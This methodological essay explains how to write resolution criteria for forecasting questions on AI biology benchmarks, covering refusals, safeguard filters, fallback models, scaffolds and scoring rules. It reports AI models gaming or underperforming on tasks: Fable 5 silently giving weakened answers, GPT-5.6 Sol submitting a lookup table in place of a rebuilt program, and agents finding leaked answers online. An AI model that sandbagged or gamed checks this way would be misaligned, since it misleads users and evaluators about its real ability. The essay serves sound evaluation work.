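After the August update to ChatGPT, two models called GPT-5.6 Sol were in use at once. The new one ran in ChatGPT's ordinary chats, while the July version stayed in ChatGPT Work and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. On OpenAI's protein-binding test, the July model solved 7.6% of tasks within four attempts and the August model solved 5.27%. On the DNA design test, they scored 13.7% and 12.55%. Both models were far below OpenAI's thresholds, so the difference didn't affect the company's risk rating. But a forecasting question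 about whether GPT-5.6 Sol would score at least 7% on the protein test would have resolved Yes for the July model and No for the August model.

An update to an older model can also change the score a newer model has to beat. OpenAI takes its comparison scores for older models from recent versions of them, and warns that these scores may differ slightly from those it published at launch. A milestone such as "beats GPT-5.5 by five points" should therefore state GPT-5.5's score as a number.

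When Fable 5 came out, it gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about machine-learning research without telling the user. After complaints, Anthropic switched to notifying users whenever the model refuses a request or passes it to a less capable model, as it already did for biology, according to *Behold Mythos!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A similar hidden change in biology would lower a test score without the evaluator knowing why. Evaluators can guard against this by recording the exact model version and date of each run, and by repeating a small fixed set of questions to see whether the answers have changed.

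A model can also change between its test and its launch. SecureBio received its last configurations of GPT-6.2 Astra on 6 November. Keverenge reports that OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux later wrote that the company had made substantial changes in the three to four days before the launch on 17 November. These changes came at about the time of SecureBio's final report, or after it, so SecureBio's VCT score of 61% comes from a version that predates them. The changes may have had nothing to do with biology, and there is no sign that they affected performance on the VCT.

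OpenAI tested near-final checkpoints of its August models for cybersecurity, and stated that it had added no new training designed to improve hacking skills between those checkpoints and the launch. A biology criterion could require a similar statement about biology skills. Without one, the question writer could accept a pre-release score only if it exceeds the threshold by several points.

For each automated biology test in its report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran several checkpoints and reported the highest score. This is sensible in a safety assessment, where underestimating a model is worse than overestimating it, but the reported scores may not all come from the same checkpoint. Suppose one checkpoint scores 58% on VCT and 50% on ProtocolQA, and another scores 54% and 56%. Anthropic would report 58% and 56%, and a milestone that requires 55% on both tests would appear to have been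 met, although neither checkpoint met it.

Developers also withdraw models. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT in June and replaced it in August. Outsiders can't rerun a disputed test on a withdrawn model, so the resolver should save the score and test conditions when they are published. If the milestone is about ability, a withdrawal shouldn't undo a Yes, because the developer has already shown that it can build such a model. If it is about access, the question writer may want to require 30 days of continuous availability, so that a model withdrawn after a few days doesn't count.

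### Several models behind one answer

Fable 5 with its fallback is a product made of two models, and its score depends on how the evaluator treats the fallback's answers. Suppose the main model answers 250 of VCT's questions and gets 60% right, while the fallback answers the other 72 and gets 40% right. The product scores about 56% overall, but an evaluator who drops the fallback's answers would report 60%. This choice has already come up on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI pointed out that the leaderboard results for Fable 5.2 left out nine tasks that had used a fallback model. For a milestone about what people can use, the whole product's score is the right one, because users get the fallback's answers too.

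Outsiders can combine models too. If three models each get 55% of questions right and make their mistakes independently, at least two will be right on about 57.5% of the questions (0.55³ + 3 × 0.55² × 0.45). Real models tend to miss the same hard questions, so the gain from a simple vote could be smaller. It seems fair to count a combination of models when the bar is set by a team of virologists. But someone could keep trying combinations until one passes, so a criterion that allows combinations should require the builder to choose one before seeing any results on the test.

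## Deciding how safeguards and refusals are counted

On biology tests, a capable model may refuse questions it could answer correctly, because its developer wants to avoid helping someone make a weapon. A missing answer is therefore harder to score than on a mathematics test, where models almost never refuse and it can count as wrong. SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT), which covers laboratory work on a few especially worrying pathogens, provides an extreme example. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the test, but on the questions it answered it scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which refused almost nothing. Opus 4 is therefore one of the best models on this test if the evaluator excludes refusals, and one of the worst if refusals count as wrong answers.

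### Trained refusals and outside filters

Developers train models to respond to some questions with a written refusal. They also run classifiers, separate and smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the ones they flag. Evaluators usually send questions through an API, which lets other software use a model. When a classifier blocks a request or answer, the API normally returns a code that marks the block, so evaluators can tell it apart from a refusal the model generated.

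Filters can account for most refusals. In *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, the biology software company LatchBio gave AI systems 61 legitimate research tasks and found that filters blocked 40% of them for GPT-5.5, while the model itself refused 4%. For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sent 141 protein-design prompts to 19 models and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. Almost all the refusals from Anthropic's models had the same reason code, which the researchers take as a sign that these refusals depend more on how the model is accessed than on the model itself.

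The production version has all of these safeguards on. Variants with some or all safeguards off exist for testing, and a report needs to specify which are missing. The version of GPT-5.5 that SecureBio tested had no outside filters but kept its trained refusals. OpenAI also gave SecureBio a "railfree" variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, which had neither kind of biological safeguard.

### Three scoring rules

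An evaluator can handle refusals in three ways:

- Count them as wrong, and divide the correct answers by all the questions.
- Drop them, and divide the correct answers by the questions the model answered. This gives the refusal-corrected score.
- Test a safeguards-off variant, so that few or no refusals remain.

The first two rules rank OpenAI's models differently on SecureBio's World Class Bio test. The last column below shows each refusal-corrected score multiplied by the share of questions answered.

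| Model | Refused | Score with refusals dropped | Score with refusals counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | About 16% | 63.2% | About 53% |
| GPT-5.4 | About 16% | 57.2% | About 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | About 16% | 56.2% | About 47% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.9% | 53.2% | About 51% |

GPT-5.5 is three points behind GPT-5.2 when refusals are dropped and more than three points ahead when they count as wrong. The table treats 53.2% as a refusal-corrected score; if that score already counts refusals as wrong, GPT-5.5's lead when they count as wrong is larger. A forecasting question on whether GPT-5.5 would beat GPT-5.2 on this test could therefore have resolved yes or no, depending on how refusals were counted.

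This comparison may be unfair to the older models. On a separate test of refusals, SecureBio ran GPT-5.4 with its filters on and GPT-5.5 with its filters off, and warned that this prevented a clear conclusion about GPT-5.5's safeguards in normal use. If the older models also faced filters on World Class Bio, some of the gap between 16% and 4.9% comes from the set-up, and counting refusals as wrong would penalise GPT-5.2 for a filter that GPT-5.5 didn't have.

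How refusals are counted matters most when a model refuses everything. SecureBio tests whether AI agents could defeat the checks that sellers of synthetic DNA run on orders. Every production configuration of GPT-6.2 Astra refused every request, which gives a score of zero if refusals count as wrong and no score if they are excluded. The railfree variant scored 69.8%.

### When the refused questions differ from the rest

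A refusal-corrected score is a fair estimate of a model's ability only if the refused questions are about as hard for it as the others. If a model answers a share a of the test and gets a share c of those answers right, its score without refusals would be between ac, if it got every refused question wrong, and ac + (1 − a), if it got them all right. On World Class Bio, this range is about 47% to 63% for GPT-5.2 and about 51% to 55% for GPT-5.5. The ranges overlap, so the results don't show which model would score higher without refusals. GPT-5.2 would match GPT-5.5's 53.2% if it answered about 37% of its refused questions correctly. For Opus 4 on HPCT, the range is more than 90 percentage points wide.

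Models do not refuse questions at random. When LatchBio tested Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, the model almost always refused tasks on pathogen biology but never those on model organisms such as zebrafish. On one benchmark it answered only 7 of 100 tasks. LatchBio said it was hard to compare Fable 5.1 with Claude Opus 5 because there were so few answers and the attempted tasks differed in difficulty. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), the paper on LatchBio's 61 research tasks and a companion set with hidden hazards, concludes that refusals depend more on the wording of a request than on the biology behind it. Questions with alarming vocabulary are therefore likely to be the first to go unanswered, whether they are hard or easy.

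Excluding refused questions from the score can help a model pass. For example, a model might get 70% right on a test's 200 questions about routine methods and 40% right on its 100 questions about dangerous pathogens, for an overall score of 60%. If it refuses all the pathogen questions, its refusal-corrected score is 70%, and it passes a 65% milestone that it would have missed by answering them. If it would have done better on the pathogen questions than on the routine ones, the corrected score would be too low instead.

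One solution is to compare two models only on questions that both answered. Comparisons with human experts need the same restriction, since experts might also score higher without the pathogen questions. A second solution is to limit how many questions a model can refuse. SecureBio's charts fade the results of models that refused more than 25% of a test and add a warning sign above 90%. Those cut-offs suit a chart, but 25% is too high for a milestone, because the true score of a model that refused a quarter of the questions could fall anywhere in a 25-point range.

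### Four variants of GPT-6.2 Astra

The four variants of GPT-6.2 Astra that scored about 59% to 62% on VCT share one checkpoint and differ only in their safeguards. SecureBio excluded refusals from all four scores, so the similar results suggest that these safeguards have little effect on a model's accuracy on the virology questions it answers. They also reduce the concern that removing refusal training might damage a model's knowledge and make the safeguards-off variant a poor guide to the original.

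Refusal-corrected scores don't measure how much help an ordinary user would get under production safeguards, as SecureBio points out. A variant could refuse half the test and still score 60% on the other half. The three-point spread between variants can also decide a close question. A 60% milestone falls inside that range, so the criterion would have to name the variant or accept the best score.

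With its filters off, GPT-5.5 refused no VCT questions, so its score was the same whether refusals were dropped or counted as wrong. VCT's lack of overtly hazardous material probably helps explain the absence of refusals. The counting rule is likely to matter more for forecasting questions about HPCT or tests of agents.

### Refusals that contain an answer

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a refusal. In one of SecureBio's protein-design tasks, GPT-5.5's response included a refusal statement in every run but still earned points because it then provided part of what the task required. SecureBio's refusal-corrected scores for these tasks exclude every run with a refusal statement, even if the rest of the response would have earned points.

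SecureBio researchers Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) use a different definition in *BioTIER*, a set of 542 prompts for measuring refusals. They count a blocked response as a refusal, and three AI graders vote on the others, checking only whether the response contains the substance of what the user asked for. Under this rule, a partial answer with a warning is not a refusal, but a vague answer that avoids the question is. The difference affects many models, since Weidener and colleagues found that half of the 18 leading models they examined tended to hedge but still help with the riskiest prompts.

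Suppose a model attempts a task 20 times. Twelve runs contain a refusal, but six of those also contain a correct answer. Six of the other eight runs are correct.

| How the evaluator counts | Correct runs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Every run with a refusal statement is wrong | 6 of 20 | 30% |
| The evaluator grades whatever the model wrote | 12 of 20 | 60% |
| Runs with a refusal statement are dropped | 6 of 8 | 75% |
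| Only runs without an answer are dropped | 12 of 14 | 86% |

The cleanest rule for a milestone about ability is to grade any answer the model gives, regardless of the surrounding text. This is easy to apply on VCT, where a response either selects some of the statements or doesn't. A criterion should also cover empty responses. BioTIER counts a response as a refusal if both the answer and the model's visible reasoning are empty, which makes sense when measuring refusals. On an ability test, dropping every empty response would also exclude failures where the model ran out of time on a hard question.

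### Refusal rates change within weeks

BioTIER has 398 prompts that a model should refuse for general users and 144 that it should answer, some of them close to the boundary. Marshall and colleagues first tested four leading models in spring 2026 and repeated the tests on 2 July with the same prompts and grading. SecureBio now repeats the test regularly, and its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports two more changes.

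| Model | Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hazardous prompts refused | 45.5% | 73.5% (July) |
| GPT-5.5 | Hazardous prompts refused | 67.2% | 52.3% (July) |
| Grok 4.20 | Hazardous prompts refused | 80.2% | 68.0% (July) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Hazardous prompts refused | 94.9% | 95.0% (July) |
| Grok 4.7 | Hazardous prompts refused | 88.5% (early October) | About 80% (early November) |
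| Claude Opus 5.5 | Permitted prompts answered | 37.3% (29 October) | 56.7% (5 November) |

SecureBio found that the outside filters caused the autumn changes. At first the model generated all of Gemini's refusals, but later almost all of them were filter blocks, which suggests that Google added or tightened a filter. Developers can adjust filters without changing the model or its name, and Marshall and colleagues warn that this complicates comparisons between models tested on different days.

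Suppose a milestone depends on a biology test, and a model gets 60% of its answers right while its answer rate rises as Opus 5.5's did on the permitted prompts. If refusals counted as wrong, its score would rise from about 22% to 34% in a week, even though its knowledge hadn't changed. A refusal-corrected score would be steadier, but it could still change because the model would be answering a different set of questions. Nobody outside the company can restore last month's filters to check a disputed score, so the evaluator should publish the refusal rate along with the score.

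The instructions that come with a test can also affect how often models refuse. Weidener and colleagues varied the general instruction given to five models on 36 of their prompts. Refusal rates changed by no more than 6.7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models, but by 27 to 87 points for the other three. Evaluators should therefore keep this instruction the same for every model and publish it.

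### Requests that go to a weaker model

Claude Fable 5's results are even harder to count because some requests go to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. An August update cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%, but virology requests still went to Claude Opus 5. Someone who ran VCT on Fable 5 in Anthropic's app would probably have been testing Opus 5 much of the time.

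The result also depends on where the tester runs the model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the company's apps switch models automatically and label the answer with the model that wrote it. The conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, so a tester should start a new conversation for every question. Through the API, a blocked request gets no answer unless the customer has set up a fallback.

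Evaluators count refusals in different ways. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) published a blended score for Fable 5 that included answers from Claude Opus 4.8, which stepped in on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. Vals AI, another testing firm, calculated scores both with the fallback's answers and with refusals marked as failures. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Fable 5 ranked second with 93.18% when the fallback's answers were included and 94th with 55.56% when refusals were marked as failures.

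Those two figures also give a rough estimate of Fable 5's own accuracy. The 93.18% includes correct answers from the fallback, Opus 4.8, to 37.6% of the questions, so Fable 5 itself answered at most 62.4% of the test. It got 55.56% of the whole test right, which puts its refusal-corrected score at 89% or higher. The 55.56% is therefore a poor measure of what the model knows about science.

The gap was wider on SRE Bench, a test outside biology. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that fallback models helped with 195 of the 262 tasks. Fable 5.1 and the fallback models together scored 22.90%, or 10.69% if assisted tasks count as failures. These percentages correspond to 60 and 28 completed tasks, so Fable 5.1 completed 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone, or 42%. The same runs can therefore be scored as 11%, 23% or 42%. The 42% may overstate the model's ability if the 67 tasks were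 easier than the rest.

Routing can also change after a milestone has been met. When Anthropic re-released Fable 5 with a new cybersecurity filter, Mercor found that the model's score on a coding test had dropped by about 10 points, to 54.8%. A similar change to a biology filter could turn a narrow pass on a test of the production version into a fail.

### Choosing a rule

For a question about what ordinary users can get, the evaluator should test the production version and count refusals as wrong. The evaluator should also set up any fallback as it is in the developer's app and count its answers. This rule requires no special access and avoids the selection problem, but forecasters must then predict filter policy as well as AI progress, because a stricter filter could turn a Yes into a No even as the underlying models improve. There also isn't always a single public version to test, since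 Anthropic has a programme that gives life science professionals access to models with looser biology safeguards.

A safeguards-off variant is the best choice for a forecasting question about ability. Its score covers the test questions that worry biosecurity experts most, and it doesn't change when a company adjusts a filter. But developers decide who can test these variants, so few people can check the result. Refusal-corrected scores are a reasonable substitute when the model refuses only a few test questions.

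Model ability seems the better basis for a milestone meant to warn of biological risk. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey estimated a much lower risk when they assumed strong safeguards alongside a dangerous capability, so it helps to forecast capability and safeguards separately. A milestone that combines them could stay unmet because models are weak or because filters are strict, and those situations call for different responses.

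There is also a useful asymmetry. A model that reaches the threshold with refusals counted as wrong has shown the ability, because answering more questions could only have raised its score. A model that falls short may just have refused too much. This wording for an ability milestone uses that fact, with 5% as a placeholder:

The evaluator may test any variant of the model but must state which safeguards were on. If the model answers a question, the evaluator grades the answer, even if the response also contains a warning or a refusal. Answers from a fallback model count as refusals. If the model refuses 5% or fewer of the questions, the evaluator drops the refused questions from the score. If it refuses more than 5%, the refused questions count as wrong.

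Under the 5% limit, one extra percentage point of refusals can decide whether a model passes. A model that gets 72% of its answers right would pass a 70% milestone if it refused 5% of the questions, but if it refused 6%, the refusals would count as wrong and it would fail with a score of 67.7%. To avoid this, a question writer could count every refusal as wrong, but some capable models would then pass late, or not until someone tests a variant with safeguards off.

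## Setting the rules for tools, web access and scaffolds

In a 2026 test of virus-database searches, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 got 16.9% of answers right when it could search the web and run code. With the same questions and marking, it got 92.8% right when the testers also told it to use a program written for that database. The outcome of a forecasting question about this test would therefore depend on whether the resolution criterion allowed that program.

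### What a scaffold does

A language model only produces text, and a scaffold turns some of that text into actions. Suppose the task is to count the published gene sequences of a certain virus that researchers collected in one region between two dates. A typical attempt goes like this:

1. The scaffold sends the model the task, a list of tools and instructions for calling them.
2. The model asks for a web search on how to query the database.
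3. The scaffold runs the search and adds the results to the conversation.
4. The model writes a short program to query the database, and the scaffold runs it and returns the output or an error message.
5. The model corrects the program and tries again, or accepts the count and submits it.
6. The scaffold stops once the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on steps, time or money.

Many evaluators use a simple version of this loop called ReAct, in which the model alternates between written reasoning and tool calls. "Harness" is a riskier word than "scaffold" in a criterion, because *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation harness" for the software that hosts and grades the test.

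Tool access comes in roughly four levels.

| Level | What the model can use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | The question and whatever it learned in training | A chatbot with search switched off |
| Model with web search | A search engine and the pages it finds | A chatbot with search switched on |
| General scaffold | Search, code and files, in a loop that suits many kinds of task | A coding agent such as OpenAI's Codex |
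| Scaffold built for the test | Tools or instructions designed around one kind of question | An agent that searches a library of biology papers |

The last two levels can overlap, because an agent that can run code and reach the internet may find and install a specialist tool without being told to.

### What tools add

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares four downloadable models with and without tools. On LitQA2, where each question depends on a detail from a particular research paper, Meta ran the models alone and then with PaperQA2, a literature-search tool from FutureHouse. On SeqQA, which covers routine work with DNA and protein sequences, Meta gave them Python with biology libraries as the tool. The models could make up to five tool calls per question.

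The four models scored below human experts on every LAB-Bench test Meta used except LitQA2, where PaperQA2 raised scores greatly. A forecasting question about reaching expert level on LitQA2 would therefore depend on whether its rules allow such a tool, while one about SeqQA would resolve No with or without Python. But Meta had loaded PaperQA2 with all the papers the questions were based on, so it would probably be less helpful to someone who had to search the whole scientific literature.

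*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) tested frontier models on more than 1,900 tasks in a harder successor to LAB-Bench. Web search and code helped models a great deal in finding facts in papers, patents and clinical trials. On sequence tasks, tools also brought the models' scores closer together. Tools helped much less when a model had to find the right record in a specialist database.

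Nasri, Gurev and colleagues (2026) address that weakness in *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery*. They wrote 120 queries for a virus database and found the correct counts by hand on its website. Six agents tried each query three times with their usual tools and three more times with instructions to use gget virus, a search program the researchers had written.

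| Agent | Usual tools | With gget virus | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 92.8% | 75.9 |
| Biomni (runs on Claude Sonnet 4) | 22.5% | 90.0% | 67.5 |
| Edison Analysis | 40.0% | 93.1% | 53.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 67.1% | 98.9% | 31.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.2% | 98.3% | 15.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.3% | 99.7% | 8.4 |

All six agents reach a 90% milestone with gget virus, but only GPT-5.5 reaches it without the tool. "A biology scaffold" would be too vague a condition here. Biomni, a scaffold for biomedical research, scored less than six points above plain Claude Sonnet 4, while gget virus, a single database program, added 76 points.

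The program also shrank the gap between the best and worst agents from 74 points to under 10. Meta warns that good tools can hide differences between models this way. Allowing a dedicated tool is therefore a poor choice for a question about which of two models is better, but reasonable for one about what a well-equipped user could do.

Offering a tool doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. GPT-5.2 Pro didn't use gget virus in 25 of its 360 runs, despite being instructed to. GPT-5.5 once found and used the program without being told about it. That run produced its only correct answer in three tries at that query.

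### Literature agents reached expert scores first

On LitQA2, an agent with specialist tools scored about as well as experts, while models without search still scored lower. Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, ran PaperQA2 as an agent that could revise its own searches. It answered 66.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 67.7% for nine people who had, or were studying for, doctorates in biology or a related science. They could use any online tool, had about a week, and were paid more for correct answers.

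PaperQA2 clearly beat the experts on precision, the share of attempted questions answered correctly, by 85.2% to 73.8%. It declined to answer about 22% of the questions. "Will an AI beat experts on LitQA2?" would therefore have resolved Yes on precision and No on accuracy. Most of the search systems in the study beat the frontier models without search on both measures. PaperQA2 was also significantly less accurate when it followed a fixed sequence of steps instead of running in a loop.

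Three months later, *Aviary* (Narayanan, Ponnapati and colleagues, 2024) trained agents based on Llama-3.1-8B, a small downloadable model, to use tools for literature and DNA questions. By taking the most common of several answers, the agents beat both human experts and frontier models, at up to 100 times lower cost. The literature test had only 49 questions, so each was worth about two percentage points. Even so, a milestone limited to the largest models working without tools would have excluded both this result and PaperQA2's.

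General agents have since caught up on some tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 91.3% on virus-database queries without the special program, close to Claude Sonnet 4's score with it. But general agents are still weak at planning whole experiments. *BenchBench-Cloning* (Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems in October 2026 on 65 tasks in planning how to build DNA constructs. GPT-6 Astra came first with 30.6%, and the others scored between 8.6% and 22.2%.

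### One scaffold for every model

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), a SecureBio test of agents on practical molecular biology, gives every model the same tools. The researchers ran eight models ten times on each of three tasks. They used Inspect, a testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute, and set each model to its highest reasoning effort.

In one task, the agent writes a program that makes a laboratory robot join pieces of DNA by a standard method. The agent can search the web, run code and test its program in the robot maker's simulator. An automatic grader gives partial credit for steps such as calculating the right volumes. With refusals excluded, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored a perfect 1.00. GPT-5.4 scored 0.73 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.51, while human experts averaged 0.20.

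A small fault in the agents' web tool could have spoiled this comparison. The agents kept trying to look up the manual for the DNA assembly kit, but the tool couldn't retrieve it. The human experts could read it online, so SecureBio put a copy in the agents' files.

The nine experts who did the robot task also worked under different conditions from the models. They had up to five hours and could use the internet, but not AI. Their instructions were an earlier version that gave more hints about the method but didn't mention the simulator. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* notes that models outpaced the experts most consistently at coding. The gap between 0.20 and 1.00 therefore partly reflects programming skill, although SecureBio corrected simple syntax errors before marking.

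In another task, designing DNA fragments, a biologist would normally use a dedicated design tool instead of writing a program. Liu and colleagues recommend that experts in future comparisons use their usual tools, even if the agents have different ones. This is the better meaning of "equal tools" for a milestone, because denying experts their normal software lowers the score an AI has to beat.

The researchers also tried the robot task in a real laboratory with OpenAI's o4-mini-high. A person pasted each error message back to the model until its program ran, and all three DNA assemblies worked. The model had done worse in the computer-based test, probably because it didn't always check its work thoroughly in the simulator. A scaffold that requires the model to check its work before submitting might therefore raise its score without adding any tools.

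### Changing the general scaffold

General scaffolds with similar tools often, but not always, give similar scores. In *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), coding agents had to rebuild published biology software from a description. One target was ProteinMPNN, which designs protein sequences. The researchers compared a ReAct loop with two commercial coding scaffolds, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and expressed each score as a percentage of the original software's performance.

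Switching scaffolds changed scores by at most 1.6 percentage points for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi K3, a downloadable model, dropped from 71.9% with ReAct to 0.0% with Claude Code when it had the full paper, probably because of faulty tool calls. Each combination had only one attempt, so the small differences could be chance. Kimi K3's drop is less likely to be chance, because its score also fell sharply when it had only the paper's abstract.

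Scaffolds can change the question a model sees. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran six models on safety tests unrelated to biology. Two of three scaffolds changed the average score by less than two points. The third, which split each question into smaller jobs for several copies of the model and often dropped the answer options, lowered the average by 7.3 points. A scaffold that dropped the answer options on VCT would be useless, since a model can't judge statements it hasn't seen.

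The general instructions in a scaffold matter less, but they can still decide a close case. When Meta tried six versions on its own model, scores on VCT's text-only questions ranged from 20.2% to 24.0%. The human expert score was 22%, so the model was above or below it depending on the wording. The uncertainty on the model's main VCT result was about six points, so chance could explain the whole range. Meta used the best-performing setting, which had no general instructions, for its main text-only biology results.

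### Answers that agents find online

An agent with web access may find a test's answers instead of working them out. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for this on six medical question sets and distinguished three kinds of leak. In the mildest, search results include sites that host or discuss the test. In the second, a page contains the question's wording or source but not the answer. In the most serious, a page contains both the question and the answer.

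MedMCQA, an older set of medical exam questions, had the worst leaks. The agent Tongyi DeepResearch scored 72.5% on it without web search and 87.3% with web search. When searching, the agent found a page with the answer for almost a quarter of the questions. Without those questions, its score with web search would be about 85%, so most of the 15-point gain seems to come from legitimate research. This estimate is rough because the leaked questions may have been easier or harder than the rest. Across the six sets, Wang and colleagues found that leaks inflated scores by up to 4%.

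Only the most serious kind of leak, where the agent finds the answer itself, seems worth disqualifying. On MedMCQA, the agent got only 62% right when it found the question's wording or source but not the answer, though this may be because it searched most on the questions it found hardest. A good researcher would also read the paper behind a question.

Leaks are less likely on VCT because its questions are private. But an agent might paste part of a question into a search engine, which would expose that text to another company. The owner of a private test may therefore have good reason to forbid web access, even if this lowers scores.

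Evaluators have several defences:

- **Blocked sites.** They can block pages known to carry the answers, or allow only a list of approved sites, as Nasri and colleagues did for the Claude and GPT models.
- **Cut-off dates.** Nearly all of the virus-database queries count only records released before a stated date, so later additions don't change the right answer. A search tool could similarly exclude pages newer than the test.
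- **Transcript checks.** A transcript records each search, page and tool call, so a reader can see where an answer came from.

Automated transcript checks can miss answer leaks. On one set of medical questions, the checker that Wang and colleagues used caught 83% of the leaks that people had identified and raised no false alarms. If it flagged 10 of VCT's 322 questions, it would probably have missed about two more, enough to change the score by about 0.6 percentage points. A person should therefore read the transcripts when a score is within about a point of the milestone.

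Blocking web access doesn't rule out shortcuts or recall from training. Muthupandiyan and colleagues gave their agents no web access and asked GPT-5.6 Sol to rebuild a program that generates new protein structures. In all six attempts, it instead submitted a lookup table of known structures, which scored between about 90% and 105% of the original program's result. An automated check of 72 attempts across the study found clear signs in seven that the agent remembered details of the original software from training, and weaker signs in another 17.

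Transcripts can also show that a score is too low. Kirgis and colleagues cite evaluations in which adding a missing tool raised performance by more than 10%. In Laurent and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 Pro did badly on tasks with attached files because the connection they used didn't accept the right file types, a failure that a resolver who knew only the score would have attributed to the model.

### Tailored scaffolds and tool bans

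Results from tailored scaffolds arguably reflect the engineers' work as much as the model's ability. The gget virus program, for example, copies how the database's website filters records, and the answer key came from that website. When the location field is empty, the program looks for a country in the virus's name, as the website does. But anyone can download the program, and someone who needs those records would want it to match the website. The 92.8% result fairly measures what Claude Sonnet 4 can do with the program, though it is a poor measure of the model alone.

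Testing a scaffold on new questions can show whether engineers have merely tuned it to one test. FutureHouse wrote 101 of LitQA2's 248 questions after finishing most of the engineering on its PaperQA2 agent, and the agent's accuracy on them didn't differ significantly from its accuracy on the earlier questions. A criterion that accepts tailored scaffolds should require a similar check, or at least questions that the builders haven't seen.

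The rules also have to cover specialist biology software. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that agents could already carry out initial interactions with such tools. If a protein-design program does the hardest part of a task, a high score is weak evidence of the language model's own skill. A milestone about that skill should exclude such programs, but one about what people can achieve with AI can allow them.

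A complete tool ban may instead understate what people get from a model in practice, since many who use AI for laboratory work can search the web. Testing the model alone is still useful for comparing models over time, because it is cheap to repeat and prevents the model from finding leaked answers online. As a middle course, Sivakumar and colleagues blocked internet access but supplied the necessary files and analysis software. This suits planning tasks, where everything the agent needs can fit in a folder.

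For a milestone meant to warn of biological risk, the model should have at least web search and code tools. Someone trying to cause harm wouldn't follow a tool ban and could use a good scaffold that someone else had built.

### Wording for three kinds of rule

An open rule accepts any scaffold, which suits an early warning:

> Any scaffold counts, including one built for this test, if its builders had not seen the scored questions. The model may use web search, code, databases and specialist biology software. Nobody may help the model during a run. The evaluator must check the transcript of every correct answer. If the model found a page containing both the question and its answer, the evaluator must block that page and run the question again.

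The main drawback is that forecasters have to predict how hard other people will work on scaffolds. A question might resolve No only because nobody tried. Checking the transcripts could also take a long time on a large test, so a question writer might let an automated checker do the first pass.

A fixed rule names one scaffold and is better for comparing models:

The model must run in the ReAct agent from version 0.3.259 of Inspect, with web search, Python and a command line. It may not use other AI models or software written for this test. The evaluator may repair a fault that prevents a model from calling these tools, but must publish the repair. If the threshold is a human score, the people tested must have had web access and their usual software.

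The version number and tools are placeholders. The repair clause covers cases like Kimi K3's, where a score of zero probably reflected a mismatch between the model and the scaffold. A fixed scaffold may still increasingly understate what new models can do, because, as Kirgis and colleagues note, developers' own training can make their models perform worse in open-source scaffolds. Sivakumar and colleagues dealt with this by running each model in its developer's own scaffold where possible. That is fairer to each model, but the results then compare scaffolds as well as models.

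A budget rule leaves the scaffold open but limits what it can spend:

> Any scaffold counts if each attempt at a question costs no more than $5 and takes no more than two hours. The cost includes every model call, paid tool and rented computer, at public prices on the day of the run. If an attempt reaches either limit, the evaluator grades whatever the model has submitted by then.

At $5 per question, one run of VCT could cost up to $1,610. The same limit would rule out most of the software-rebuilding work in Muthupandiyan and colleagues' study, where average costs ranged from about $13 to $31 per attempt, so the limit has to suit the task. Sivakumar and colleagues used a two-hour limit instead. Time limits can favour fast models over more capable ones, and a busy server could make a slow model miss the deadline. A cost limit avoids these problems but becomes looser as prices fall. If a model's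 price halves before the forecasting question closes, the same $5 buys twice as much work, and a model that failed at first could pass without having improved.

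## Setting the number of attempts, the effort and the margin of error

A larger budget can also allow more attempts at each question, and the score then depends on how the evaluator combines them. Suppose a model gets a question right in two out of ten attempts. It scores 20% on that question if one attempt counts, but about 78% if it has five attempts and only one needs to be right. If the evaluator takes the model's most common answer, the model may well score zero.

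### Four ways to count attempts

| Measure | When a question counts as correct |
|---|---|
| pass@1 | A single attempt is right |
| pass@k | At least one of k attempts is right |
| Majority vote | The answer the model gives most often is right |
| Best-of-n | A selector who can't see the answer key picks a right answer from n attempts |

Nine countries and the European Union recommend that evaluators state which measure they used, because the choice affects what a test measures (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, *Best Practice*).

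An evaluator could estimate pass@5 by making five attempts and checking whether any succeeded, but luck would play a large part. The usual method is to make a larger number of attempts, n, and count the correct ones, c. The evaluator then works out how often a random choice of k attempts would include at least one correct answer:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

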